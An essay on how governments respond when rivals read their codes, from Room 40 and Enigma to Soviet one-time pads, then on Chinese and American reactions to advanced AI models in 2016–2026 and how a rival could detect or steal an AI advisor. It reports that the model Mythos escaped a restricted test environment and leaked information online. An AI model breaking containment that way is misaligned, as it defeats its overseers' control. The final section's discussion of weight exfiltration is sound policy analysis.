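In the First World War, a British naval office called Room 40 read German naval and diplomatic messages. A codebook that the Russians recovered from the German cruiser Magdeburg in 1914 let the British follow German naval signals for several years. Winston Churchill, the navy minister when the war began, told part of this story in *The World Crisis* in 1923, and the British navy's official history came out the same year. The German navy then adopted Enigma, an electrical machine that used turning wheels to replace each letter with another.

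*The Room 40 Compromise* (1960), an internal study by the NSA, the American code-breaking agency, describes a crisis over ciphers in Berlin as early as 1917. It followed the publication of the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany had offered Mexico an alliance. By the peace conference of 1919, the German foreign ministry was using ciphers that the British could not break. *Why Some Intel Should Remain Secret* (2018), a post on a class blog, therefore goes too far in saying that the Germans were "completely oblivious" until the two books of 1923. The books may still have been news to the navy, though the NSA study mentions a belief that the Russians had already told the Germans about the codebook.

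The books did not inspire the Enigma machine, whose first prototypes date from 1918, according to Ostwald's *Cryptographic design flaws of early Enigma* (2023). They probably did strengthen the German navy's case for buying a machine that was already on the market. The navy ordered 50 Enigmas in 1925 and, according to Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence*, adopted Enigma as its main cipher in 1926. This timing would fit a reaction to the books, and Cecil's *A crucial edge* describes the German military as still smarting from the revelation. But a navy that relied on radio had good reason to want a modern cipher machine anyway.

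The response to a later leak is easier to trace. Amos Peaslee, a New York lawyer, represented American companies seeking compensation for German sabotage during the war. In August 1925 Admiral Reginald Hall, the former head of British naval intelligence, let him read more than 10,000 deciphered German messages, apparently without official permission. Peaslee copied 264 of them and submitted them in March 1927 to the commission hearing the claims, which gave the Germans access to them. On March 28, two weeks after his first filing, the German army's cipher specialists hurriedly met Enigma's manufacturer. On May 2 the army ordered a new model with a plugboard, a panel of cables that swapped pairs of letters.

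The decrypts may have made the army act sooner, but they did not give it the idea of variable plugging, since the manufacturer had applied for a patent on it in August 1926, seven months before the decrypts arrived. The NSA study treats the decrypts as the cause, though the captured German records do not refer to them directly. The study also points to the German foreign ministry, which spent over 200,000 Reichsmarks on cipher equipment and codebooks between 1927 and 1933, but roughly two-thirds of that was a single bill from June 1931, four years after the leak.

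Berlin also seems to have used the lawsuit to find out how the British had read its messages. German officials hinted that the messages were forgeries, but dropped the objection when Hall offered to have the code-breakers repeat their work in front of Peaslee. The study interprets this to mean that the Germans had learned that Britain had worked out their codebooks, not merely stolen them. A government that is unsure how a rival gets its information can sometimes provoke the rival into explaining.

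### The Soviet telegrams of 1927

On May 12, 1927, British police raided Arcos, a Soviet trading company in London, looking for stolen War Office documents, but did not find them. The government still wanted to break off relations with Moscow. To justify this, ministers quoted deciphered Soviet telegrams in Parliament and printed them in a white paper. One telegram was dated May 18, so Soviet officials could see that Britain was reading messages sent only days earlier.

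According to the NSA study, Moscow immediately moved all its diplomatic messages to one-time pads, sheets of random digits that the sender and recipient use once and then destroy. The University of Warwick's *The ARCOS raid and the break in Anglo-Soviet relations, 1927* calls the publication counterproductive because Britain could not break the new method.

A clerk used a codebook to turn words into groups of digits, then added digits from the pad to each group without carrying. If the code group was 4821 and the pad showed 7395, the clerk sent 1116. The recipient had the same sheet and subtracted 7395. An eavesdropper could learn nothing from 1116, because any code group could have produced it with some pad group, and all pad groups were equally likely.

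Using a sheet twice ruins this protection. Suppose P1 and P2 are code groups in two messages, and the clerks added the same pad group K to both. Subtracting one message from the other gives

(P1 + K) − (P2 + K) = P1 − P2.

The random digits cancel out, and a code-breaker who can guess part of one message can work out part of the other.

The 1927 case is the clearest of the four, because Britain published the telegrams themselves and Moscow changed its codes at once. Moscow had been warned earlier, when a British foreign secretary quoted Soviet telegrams in public. The NSA study dates this to 1924, but it was probably Lord Curzon's protest of May 1923. That earlier disclosure damaged British code-breaking only temporarily, since Britain had new telegrams to publish in 1927. The one-time pads that Moscow adopted after the 1927 publication kept most Soviet diplomatic messages secret for good.

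The exceptions came from a mistake in production. After Germany invaded in 1941, the Soviet office that made pads for the KGB produced some of them twice, presumably because it was under pressure, and sent the duplicates to offices far apart. According to a declassified history released by the Department of Defense, the American army's code-breakers compared the beginnings and endings of some 5,000 messages by machine in 1943, and that October they saw the first signs of repetition. In December 1946 Meredith Gardner read part of a message that listed scientists working on the atomic bomb. The project, later known as Venona, helped expose Klaus Fuchs. But each translation took about a year of one person's work, and the readable messages about spies in the United States all dated from 1946 or earlier.

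### Yardley's book and Japan's cipher machines

Herbert Yardley ran the Cipher Bureau, an American code-breaking office in New York that read Japanese telegrams during the Washington naval conference of 1921–22. The government closed the bureau in 1929. Yardley, out of work with a family to support, published *The American Black Chamber* in June 1931. He claimed that the bureau had deciphered more than 45,000 foreign telegrams, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Spy Who Exposed the Secrets of the Black Chamber*.

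Yardley's 1931 book may have helped persuade Japan's foreign ministry to adopt a cipher machine, but Japan was already moving in that direction. The book is usually said to have driven Japan to cipher machines, though NSA's *Herbert Yardley* (2018) says only that it prompted "some nations" to change their codes. The dates don't suggest that Japan reacted quickly. According to Station HYPO (2025), a website on naval code-breaking, in 1931 the US Navy gave the Army a full set of the Japanese diplomatic keys it had recovered since 1929. A new Japanese diplomatic system, which the Army correctly took for a machine cipher, appeared only in the winter of 1935–36. Japan called the machine Type 91, after the year 2591 in its imperial calendar, which was 1931, so its designers had probably started before Yardley published.

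The machine, which the Americans called Red, kept them out for about a year. NSA's *Pre-1952 Historical Timeline* dates the Army's first translation to February 1937. The Navy had an advantage because it could already read messages from a cipher machine used by Japanese naval attachés and suspected that the new one was similar. Japan introduced a stronger machine, Purple, in 1939, and the Americans solved it in September 1940. Meanwhile, according to *Cryptologic Challenge*, the Navy secretly "borrowed" the keys for Japan's hand ciphers from a consulate and copied them before they came into use.

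Yardley also had too much faith in cipher machines. In a June 1931 letter, he predicted that one would make American dispatches "absolutely indecipherable" and put offices like his own out of business.

### Black Friday, 1948

After the Second World War, American code-breakers read messages of the Soviet armed forces, police and industry. During 1948 they lost the ability to read one system after another. They called this Black Friday, although according to *The Korean War* (2005) the losses took several months and none came at the end of a week. On August 25 they intercepted an order from the chief of the Soviet general staff to send encrypted messages only by landline. When the Soviets resumed using the radio links, they had new systems and procedures.

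PuzzCulture's *Puzzle History*, which draws on the writer Stephen Budiansky, dates the change to November 1, when dummy messages replaced real ones on Soviet military and police links. Officials in London and Washington briefly wondered whether the Soviet Union was preparing for war.

The main suspect is William Weisband, a linguist at the American army's code-breaking agency whom the KGB had recruited in 1934. NSA's *The Days of BOURBON* concludes that he "probably" alerted Moscow. The Department of Defense history calls him a very likely contributor but also considers other causes. Soviet concern about security had been growing since 1946. Captured German code-breakers may have told Moscow which of its ciphers they had read, and Kim Philby and other British spies knew the outlines of the Allied work. A KGB report in Vassiliev's notebooks is better evidence. It says Weisband's material led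 to defensive measures that made American code-breaking much less effective. KGB officers liked to claim credit, but they were also in a position to know why those measures were taken.

The main Soviet military ciphers were still unreadable in the early 1950s, but Soviet organizations also sent a great deal of unencrypted text by radio teleprinter. The Americans built equipment to record it and hired Russian linguists to read it. They learned from it, for example, that Moscow was passing American equipment from the Second World War on to Mao Zedong's forces in China.

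### Why Germany went on trusting Enigma

Germany had repeated warnings that the Allies were reading Enigma, but kept using the machine until 1945. The first warning came in 1939, when German forces captured Polish code-breakers along with deciphered German messages. Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, based largely on postwar interrogations, describes what followed. The prisoners said they had broken Enigma, but their questioners never learned how. An army officer kept the documents from Wilhelm Fenner, a senior specialist in the armed forces' high command, because of a personal feud. German analysts decided that breaking Enigma would have required a special machine or a long punch-card operation, and they doubted that the Poles had managed either. The Poles had in fact built such machines, called bombes.

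The Germans did fix a weakness in how operators told each other the starting position of the wheels. In 1940 they also raised the number of plugboard cables from six to ten. With n cables, the number of possible plugboard settings is

26! / ((26 − 2n)! × n! × 2ⁿ),

which comes to about 100 billion for six cables and 150 trillion for ten. Such numbers were reassuring but misleading, because the Allies did not have to try every setting. They guessed a piece of the text, often because the same message had also gone out in a cipher they could read, and used machines to rule out wheel positions that did not fit.

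The German navy reviewed its ciphers in October 1941 and found no problems, according to a bibliography from the Centre for Maritime Historical Studies. Weapons and Warfare recounts that in April 1943 Admiral Karl Dönitz read a deciphered Allied report that placed five U-boats in an area where they had been resupplying. This worried him because no boat there had used its radio for several days. Captain Ludwig Stummel, who soon took charge of naval communications, maintained that repeated investigations had proved Enigma unbreakable.

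Between August 3 and 11, Allied forces turned up at every U-boat meeting at sea. The same month, German military intelligence passed on a report from an agent in the US Navy Department that the Americans were reading orders to U-boats. The naval staff wrote in its war diary that the report was very improbable, but ordered another careful check.

The German navy's worst scare came in March 1944, after the Allies sank two supply ships, the Charlotte Schliemann and the Brake, within a month in a remote part of the Indian Ocean. A U-boat captain who saw the Brake go down reported that refueling meetings "have been systematically compromised". Within 48 hours the navy was sending out emergency cipher settings based on the names of crew members. *German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher*, an American naval history, observes that these measures were aimed at an enemy who had captured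 the keys. They were not effective against code-breaking. A German inquiry then found that the Allies could have located the ships by taking bearings on their radio signals and studying traffic patterns.

Investigators also blamed radar, captured keys and treason. Most of these explanations were hard to dismiss because they were partly true. Allied radar was better, and the Allies did capture cipher settings. As Chris Intel Corner (2014) explains, German officials accepted that this would happen but thought it exposed their messages only until the next change of settings. The Allies also supplied innocent explanations for their attacks. They let commanders use a decrypt only if a second source could serve as cover, and they often sent aircraft to "discover" a ship before an attack. The pattern of attacks was ambiguous too. American analysts later counted 48 major U-boat meetings between September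 1943 and March 1944, and U-boats had reported Allied forces at only 21.

Ratcliff, in *Search for Security*, blames Germany's failure to recognize that Enigma had been broken on flawed methods and a refusal to take rather obvious signs seriously. Some of the men who assessed Enigma's security also had a stake in it. Fenner had helped develop the plugboard, and Stummel was responsible for the navy's communications. The evidence was also scattered. The navy apparently never heard about the Polish decrypts, and the high command's specialists never saw the agent's report from Washington.

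Meyer thinks the Germans suspected more than they admitted after the war. From 1943 they moved secret messages to landlines, couriers and a cipher teleprinter. In 1944 a naval lieutenant named Frowein showed that 50 letters of known text were enough to break an Enigma key. The navy then ordered new wheels, but too late. Ratcliff stresses that senior officers still trusted Enigma decades later. Both accounts can be true, because specialists could doubt Enigma without persuading anyone to replace it. An improved wheel was ready for production in February 1943, but officials put off the decision because they still considered the machine secure.

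The Allies were similarly slow. German code-breakers were reading a British naval cipher used for convoys, but the Allies did not prove it until May 1943. They replaced the cipher on June 10, according to *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*.

### What denial costs and how long it works

A government can shut out a codebreaker quickly because it controls its own codes. It doesn't need uranium or new factories, and it doesn't have to understand how its codes were broken. The Soviet Union took four years to build a bomb, but it switched to one-time pads almost as soon as it learned its codes were broken. How long the protection lasted depended mostly on how good the new system was.

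| New system | Introduced | When code-breakers could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet one-time pads | 1927 | From 1946, and only some wartime messages |
| German army Enigma with plugboard | Ordered in 1927 | December 1932 (Poland) |
| Japanese Red machine | Winter 1935–36 | February 1937 |
| Japanese Purple machine | 1939 | September 1940 |
| U-boat Enigma with a fourth wheel | February 1942 | December 1942 |
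| New Soviet military ciphers | 1948 | Main systems still unread in the early 1950s |

The German navy could have protected its messages better by doing more to strengthen Enigma. When it added a fourth wheel to the machines used by its U-boats, it shut the British out of U-boat traffic for ten months, even though it didn't know they had been reading its messages.

However, a rival has to believe it has a problem before it will respond. Moscow had proof, because a British white paper printed its telegrams. The German navy saw only that the enemy kept turning up in the right place, which it could explain in several ordinary ways. A government whose rival used an AI advisor would probably be in the German navy's position, unless a spy or a leak showed it the advice.

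The main drawback of denying rivals access to messages is inconvenience, which can be severe. By 1932 the German foreign ministry had printed more than a million sheets on a single pad-making machine, and ten years later it was struggling to get pads to its users. The Soviet order of 1948 took encrypted messages off the radio, a serious handicap for forces on the move. Dönitz could not have done the same, because he directed his U-boats by radio. Going quiet can also look like preparation for war, as it briefly did in 1948.

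Even a government that goes to this trouble may not shut the codebreakers out, because it may move its secrets to a channel that is no safer. In late 1944 the general in charge of German cipher security recommended couriers or the cipher teleprinter for the most secret messages, but the Allies were reading the teleprinter too. New codes also don't protect messages already sent. Until 1980, the Americans kept working through Soviet telegrams sent in the 1940s.

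## Responses to leading AI models, 2016–2026

In 1943 German naval officers had to guess whether the Allies were reading Enigma. Governments that fall behind in AI usually have better information, because companies advertise what their models can do and often sell access to them. It is harder for these governments to judge what a published result means for their own security. Chinese military officers had to make that judgment in 2016 about AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go.

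### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. Many experts had expected it to take another ten years for a program to beat a player of his level. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie of China, by three games to none in Wuzhen, near Shanghai.

Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, described in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) how Chinese officers and military scholars studied AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol. They took it as evidence that computers could help commanders plan and decide, since Go also rewards anticipating an opponent. The comparison was optimistic because war, unlike Go, involves hidden information and changing rules. Still, the prospect of machine advice impressed them years before any system could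 give it.

On July 20, 2017, the Chinese government published a national AI plan. Its goals were for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than a trillion yuan (about $150 billion).

Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told The New York Times in July 2017 that Lee Sedol's defeat by AlphaGo in March 2016 had been a kind of Sputnik moment for Chinese politicians. But Beijing had already named AI as an industrial priority in 2015, and it issued a three-year AI program only two months after the match. AlphaGo probably raised the priority of existing work, as Hiroshima did for the Soviet bomb project, though on a far smaller scale. China's 2017 AI plan was not a crash program, since it set targets as far off as 2030 and left much of the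 spending to companies and local governments.

### DeepSeek, January 2025

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and programming, and let anyone download it. DeepSeek had estimated that computing for the underlying model's final training run cost about $5.6 million. That figure excluded salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips, but many readers took it as the total cost of developing the model. On January 27 the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump called it a wake-up call.

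In 1957 the Soviet Union launched a satellite before the United States had done so. DeepSeek's R1 caught up with a model that an American company was already selling, so it showed that the American lead was short but still existed.

The immediate official responses were defensive. The US Navy told its members not to use DeepSeek, and Taiwan, Australia and Italy restricted it. Much of what looked like a larger response had begun before DeepSeek released R1, just as much of the apparent response to Sputnik had begun before its launch. OpenAI and its partners announced a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centers one day after R1 appeared, so they must have prepared it earlier. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Critics cited DeepSeek as evidence that these controls had failed, and supporters replied that it had trained on chips it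 bought before the rules tightened.

### What Claude Mythos could do

On April 7, 2026, the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the general public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated Chinese reactions, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos had found and patched a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used media library. The model had also escaped from a restricted test environment and leaked information onto the open internet. Anthropic said some of these skills came from general improvements in the model, not from deliberate training.

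The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* cites a later assessment in which Mythos chained hundreds of vulnerabilities and wrote working attack code on the first attempt more than 83 percent of the time. That rate depends on which flaws the testers choose, and defended networks are harder to break into than test programs, but even a much lower rate would worry power grid operators.

Anthropic gave a limited version to about a dozen American companies and organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their systems first. It committed $100 million in free use to the program, called Project Glasswing, which included no Chinese companies.

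### What Chinese analysts made of it

ChinaTalk found that few Chinese observers loudly doubted Anthropic's description of Mythos. The technology press showed slightly grudging respect, even though some Chinese users call Claude the "anti-China AI" because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports chip controls. One writer for the outlet GeekPark defended the decision to withhold Mythos, arguing that publicizing a threat prompts people to defend themselves, while releasing the capability could cause a catastrophe.

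The same writer noted that Anthropic itself had accidentally published nearly 2,000 source files of its programming tool, Claude Code, in late March, and quoted a security researcher, Aaron Turner, who thought the leak had shortened the time adversaries would need to copy America's advantage. Turner probably exaggerated, because the files showed how the tool worked but did not include the model weights.

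In a more cynical article, Founder Park, which writes for entrepreneurs, imagined Anthropic announcing that evil nations were six months to a year behind, then selling protection to companies that shared its values. Founder Park also saw a problem for every laboratory that trails the leaders. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which is impossible without access to the stronger model. Founder Park concluded that once companies stop offering their best models publicly, those behind will struggle even to find out how the leading models work.

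Analysts in China at the consulting firm IDC came closest to describing a national security problem. Chinese banks, energy companies, hospitals and government offices use much of the open-source software in which Mythos had found serious flaws. The analysts argued that Glasswing's members could learn of the flaws and fix them, while Chinese companies had to search for the flaws on their own and stayed exposed for longer.

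The analysts were partly wrong, because the maintainers of open-source programs publish their repairs and anyone in China can install them. But a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was, so an organization that learns of the repair late is in more danger than before. The analysts were also right that Glasswing's members got a head start.

Not everyone in China thought the gap was large. In 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, the blogger Wang Zhiyuan used a public ranking to argue that it had nearly closed. Users of the ranking compare two models' answers without knowing which is which. The best American model had a score of 1503 and the best Chinese one 1464. Under the ranking's formula, the stronger model should win

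1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)),

or about 56 percent of such comparisons. But the American model was Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone outside the restricted countries could buy. The ranking could not measure the lead of a model that Anthropic was keeping back, and a government that relied on it would have underestimated what Mythos could do.

### Who could use it

Anthropic refused a Chinese request for access to Mythos, in line with its existing policy. The company had never offered Claude in China, and in September 2025 it had also barred companies under majority Chinese ownership. Chinese programmers use Claude Code despite these restrictions, and ChinaTalk describes posts about Claude as everywhere on Chinese social media. Access to Mythos was easier to restrict than access to ordinary Claude models, because Anthropic had to monitor only a short list of customers.

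Press reports described a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Denials followed, and the claim remains an allegation. Using a model through somebody else's account would be much less serious than stealing its weights, because Anthropic could close the account.

On June 12 the American government ordered foreign nationals cut off from the model. The order made little practical difference to Beijing, which already had no lawful access. It most affected foreigners in allied countries and in American companies. But it was informative for a government trying to judge American intentions, because Washington had fewer commercial reasons than Anthropic to exaggerate the model's powers.

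According to The Next Web's retelling of an early August Bloomberg story, which relied on unnamed sources, Chinese officials worried that Mythos could become an offensive cyber weapon and resented being denied it for ordinary use. In September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, raised a similar concern in a published article. He listed six dangers of AI and named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as a risk to Chinese infrastructure. Stan (2026), in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*, calls such an article rare. Chen's ministry gains influence when people fear foreign technology, so it had its own reasons to raise the alarm, but the article makes the August report more believable.

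The United States did not clearly hold Mythos in the way it had held the atomic bomb. The weapon Beijing feared belonged to a private company, Anthropic, and by August the American government had banned its own agencies from using Anthropic's tools. At least officially, the ban kept most of the government from using Mythos, and Anthropic was fighting it in court.

### Distillation and threats of sanctions

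American companies accused Chinese ones of distillation well before Mythos. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It later made a similar accusation against the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models.

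In July 2026 Moonshot released a model said to rival the best American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then suggested sanctions on developers found to have stolen intellectual property, and China's Commerce Ministry promised "all necessary measures" in reply. According to Wang's commentary, three American agencies formally accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation on September 8. Beijing dismissed the claims the next day, as Newsday's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported.

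These accusations are hard to check from outside. An American company can see which accounts sent it suspicious numbers of questions, but not what happened to the answers. Chinese developers also have able researchers and publish many of their own methods, so a good Chinese model is not by itself evidence of copying. Distillation probably explains some of the rapid improvement in Chinese models, but it is unclear how much.

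Unnamed people cited in the August report said Beijing was drafting options in case Washington acted first, including sanctions and adding American AI companies to a list of restricted entities. Anthropic does no business in China, so a penalty would have cost it very little and served mainly as a signal. China had sent a stronger signal in June, when it placed export controls on two American rare-earth companies after the Pentagon added Alibaba and the carmaker BYD to a list of firms with alleged military links.

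Beijing has also reportedly discussed limiting access to Chinese models. This would be a sharp change, since China has presented itself as the country that shares AI with the world, and its companies have won users abroad by giving their models away. It would suggest that Chinese officials now think their country's models are worth withholding from others.

### The September agreement

Officials were also preparing to talk while they traded accusations. China's Commerce Ministry announced that the two governments had held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This was the first such dialogue within the trade talks, but American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI.

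Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington, and on September 26 both governments confirmed an agreement to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

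*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical. The White House wrote of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and told reporters that both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. A more important omission is that neither government explained which incidents would be serious enough to report, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

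Wang suggests that a near miss led to the channel. CNN reported on September 18, citing four sources, that an American intelligence analyst had used an AI chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot's report wrongly said that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and a boarding operation had begun before a senior analyst reread the report and had the operation called off. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese spokesman said he was not aware of the matter.

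If the story is true, it shows how bad advice from an AI system can bring two nuclear powers close to a clash even when no one has a lead. Wang's only evidence that the story caused the agreement is that CNN's report came two days before the trade talks and eight days before the announcement. The August report had already mentioned AI talks planned for the weeks before Xi's visit, so CNN's story cannot explain the dialogue, though it may have contributed to the incident channel.

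The agreement was a kind of bargaining, but it did not affect the American lead. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had said that chip controls were not on the agenda, and neither side offered the other access to its models. The channel is meant to prevent accidents and misunderstandings, which is useful to a state whether it is ahead or behind.

### What came of the November meeting

The official announcements had put the next session of the dialogue in November. When a reporter asked in October when it would take place and whether senior officials would attend, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman suggested asking the responsible authorities, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

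A commentary account linked to Chinese state media gave more detail. Its post, carried by 华尔街见闻 as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, reported that the September talks had been short of time and left the specifics for November, and it listed three tasks.

- Agree on grades of risk, including what counts as a serious loss of control over a model.
- Decide which incidents each side must report, how fast, and what happens if it doesn't.
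- Bring other countries into the discussion.

Bessent's expectations were more modest. In a speech on November 10, reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two sides would exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. A week later, it was still not public who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

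Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 for about an hour. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement goes further than the November 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

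The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention a pledge about military operations, the incident channel or a session of the dialogue. Bessent's version may still be accurate, since governments often leave things out of such accounts. But a promise that only one side has described in public is weak, and this one would be hard to verify. The promise would also permit a government to take all its military advice from a machine, as long as a person gave the order.

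By late November commentators were discussing what should come next. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (财新网, 2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued that the two governments should discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Mythos makes that a natural subject, but the proposal covers only release, so it would not apply to a company that keeps a model to itself or a government that uses one in secret.

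### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On December 5 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had been testing unreleased models in the preceding months. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed and software patches cannot remove them. The companies did not name the affected methods, and they judged that the public faced no immediate threat.

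The remedy is to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which mathematicians designed to resist quantum computers. It relies on different mathematical problems, and the new findings do not affect the American standards for it. Both companies brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. They had told the American government first, and on December 2 the NSA advised an immediate transition. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, as The Record reported that week in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...*.

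Those who found the weakness announced it themselves, although code-breakers usually hide their successes. American banks, businesses and government offices depend on the same cryptography as everyone else, so keeping quiet would have left them open to attack by anyone who made the same discovery. The companies noted that "American labs are not the only research labs".

The companies did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, restricted access to the findings, and began adding safeguards so that their models would not help others develop such attacks. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their research on cryptography, but the statement announced no pause. Withholding the methods slows rivals, but they still learn that the weaknesses exist and that AI models can find them, which may be the most useful information for a capable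 rival.

The Chinese news site China.com (中华网) covered Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement the next morning in *Anthropic和OpenAI罕见联合声明 共促密码学安全升级* (2026), a neutral summary that included no comment from the Chinese government. One day is too short to judge how Beijing or Moscow will respond. Both already use their own national cipher standards, which gives them some protection, but their standard digital signatures rely on elliptic curves, a kind of mathematics that Western systems also use. As long as the companies do not say which methods are weak, neither government can be sure that its own are safe.

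China's standards institute for commercial cryptography had invited proposals for post-quantum methods from around the world in February 2025, before the announcement. The announcement will probably speed up that work, and may also lead both governments to secretly change the ciphers on their most sensitive links. New ciphers will not protect traffic that another state has already recorded, as was the case with the Soviet telegrams of the 1940s.

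### The model or the chips?

A fair test of whether Mythos caused a response is whether the same thing was happening before April 2026.

| Response in 2026 | Standing | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of Chinese access to Mythos | Company policy | Older policy, applied to a new model |
| American order against foreign users, June | Official | Mythos |
| Suspected China-linked access to Mythos | Alleged and denied | Mythos, if it happened |
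| Chinese plans for sanctions, August | Reported from unnamed sources | American threats of sanctions over copying |
| American accusations of distillation, September | Official accusation, which Beijing rejects | Older dispute |
| Chinese minister's warning, September | Official | Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September | Official | Mixed |
| New American chip restrictions, November | Official | Older dispute |
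| Pledge on military decisions, November | Described by Bessent | Mixed, with a precedent from 2024 |
| Earlier switch to post-quantum cryptography, December | Official | Unreleased models |

By this test, the only clear responses to Mythos are an American restriction and a Chinese warning. The measures with the most money behind them are part of the dispute over chips. On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. The best chip Nvidia could sell to China under license was the H200, from its second tier. Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips, and he thought China was probably many years behind.

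The two causes overlap. Washington restricts chips partly to stop China from building models like Mythos, and a frightening model makes such restrictions easier to defend. The dialogue is the hardest case to attribute to either cause. Chinese officials were worried about Mythos while they were preparing for the dialogue, but both governments also had a trade truce to protect, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes both leaders working to keep the relationship friendly.

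There is no sign that Mythos set off a new Chinese crash program. Unlike the Soviet Union in August 1945, China in April 2026 already had a large effort under way, with several strong AI companies, a nine-year-old national plan and a costly program to make its own chips. It was short of advanced chips, which the government could not supply quickly by decree.

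## What rivals would do about an AI advisor, short of attack

A state that used an AI advisor to run its foreign policy would have no reason to publicize it, whereas Anthropic announced Mythos and DeepSeek let anyone download R1. Nothing physical would reveal the advisor either. An American plane collected dust from the first Soviet bomb within days of the test, and radio amateurs could hear Sputnik, but satellites can't distinguish a data center that answers a president's questions from one that answers students' questions.

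A rival would see only results, which it could easily put down to skill or luck. Suppose it starts out thinking there is a 5 percent chance that the holder has an advisor. Suppose also that the holder normally wins half of its disputes and would win three-quarters of them with an advisor. If the holder then wins eight of the next ten, the odds that it has one rise by a factor of

(0.75⁸ × 0.25²) / 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 6.4,

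which takes the rival's estimate from 5 percent to about 25 percent. Ten serious disputes could take a decade. Even 25 percent is generous, because a talented foreign minister, a well-placed spy or a broken code could produce the same run of wins. Revelation would therefore more likely come from a defector, a leak or a boast than from watching the holder win.

Two other differences help the rival. It can copy an advisor's weights, which makes theft more useful than it was with the bomb. An advisor also depends on people to supply it with information and act on its answers. In 1941, Stalin's government received a British report that an atomic bomb was feasible, and did nothing with it. An advisor's good advice can also go unused, and a rival can try to make that happen.

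### Getting the same advisor

After Fuchs handed over the design of the plutonium bomb, the Soviet Union still needed four years to build one, because it had no plutonium. A thief who copies an AI advisor's weights can use it as soon as he has enough chips to run it, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it. If an advisor had two trillion weights of one byte each, they could be copied over a connection of one gigabit per second in about four and a half hours. A careful owner would limit outgoing traffic. At a hundredth of that speed, the theft would take more than 18 days, which would give someone time to notice.

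Getting agents inside an AI laboratory would take much longer. Soviet intelligence did best in 1945 with agents it had recruited before Hiroshima, and an AI laboratory would probably also tighten security as soon as its secret was out. A rival that stole a model would also have to worry that it had been doctored. The CIA fed the KGB's Line X faulty chips and misleading plans, and a holder could plant a model for spies to find that gave excellent advice on everything except the holder. A genuine copy would still be useful even if the rival never followed its advice, because the rival could ask it the questions the holder's leaders were facing and estimate what they were being told.

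Distilling a model requires a great many of its answers. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A head of government who asked an advisor 20 questions a day would need over 2,000 years to produce that many, and a rival would not see the answers. Distillation is a serious option for a rival only if the holder also sells a related model to the public.

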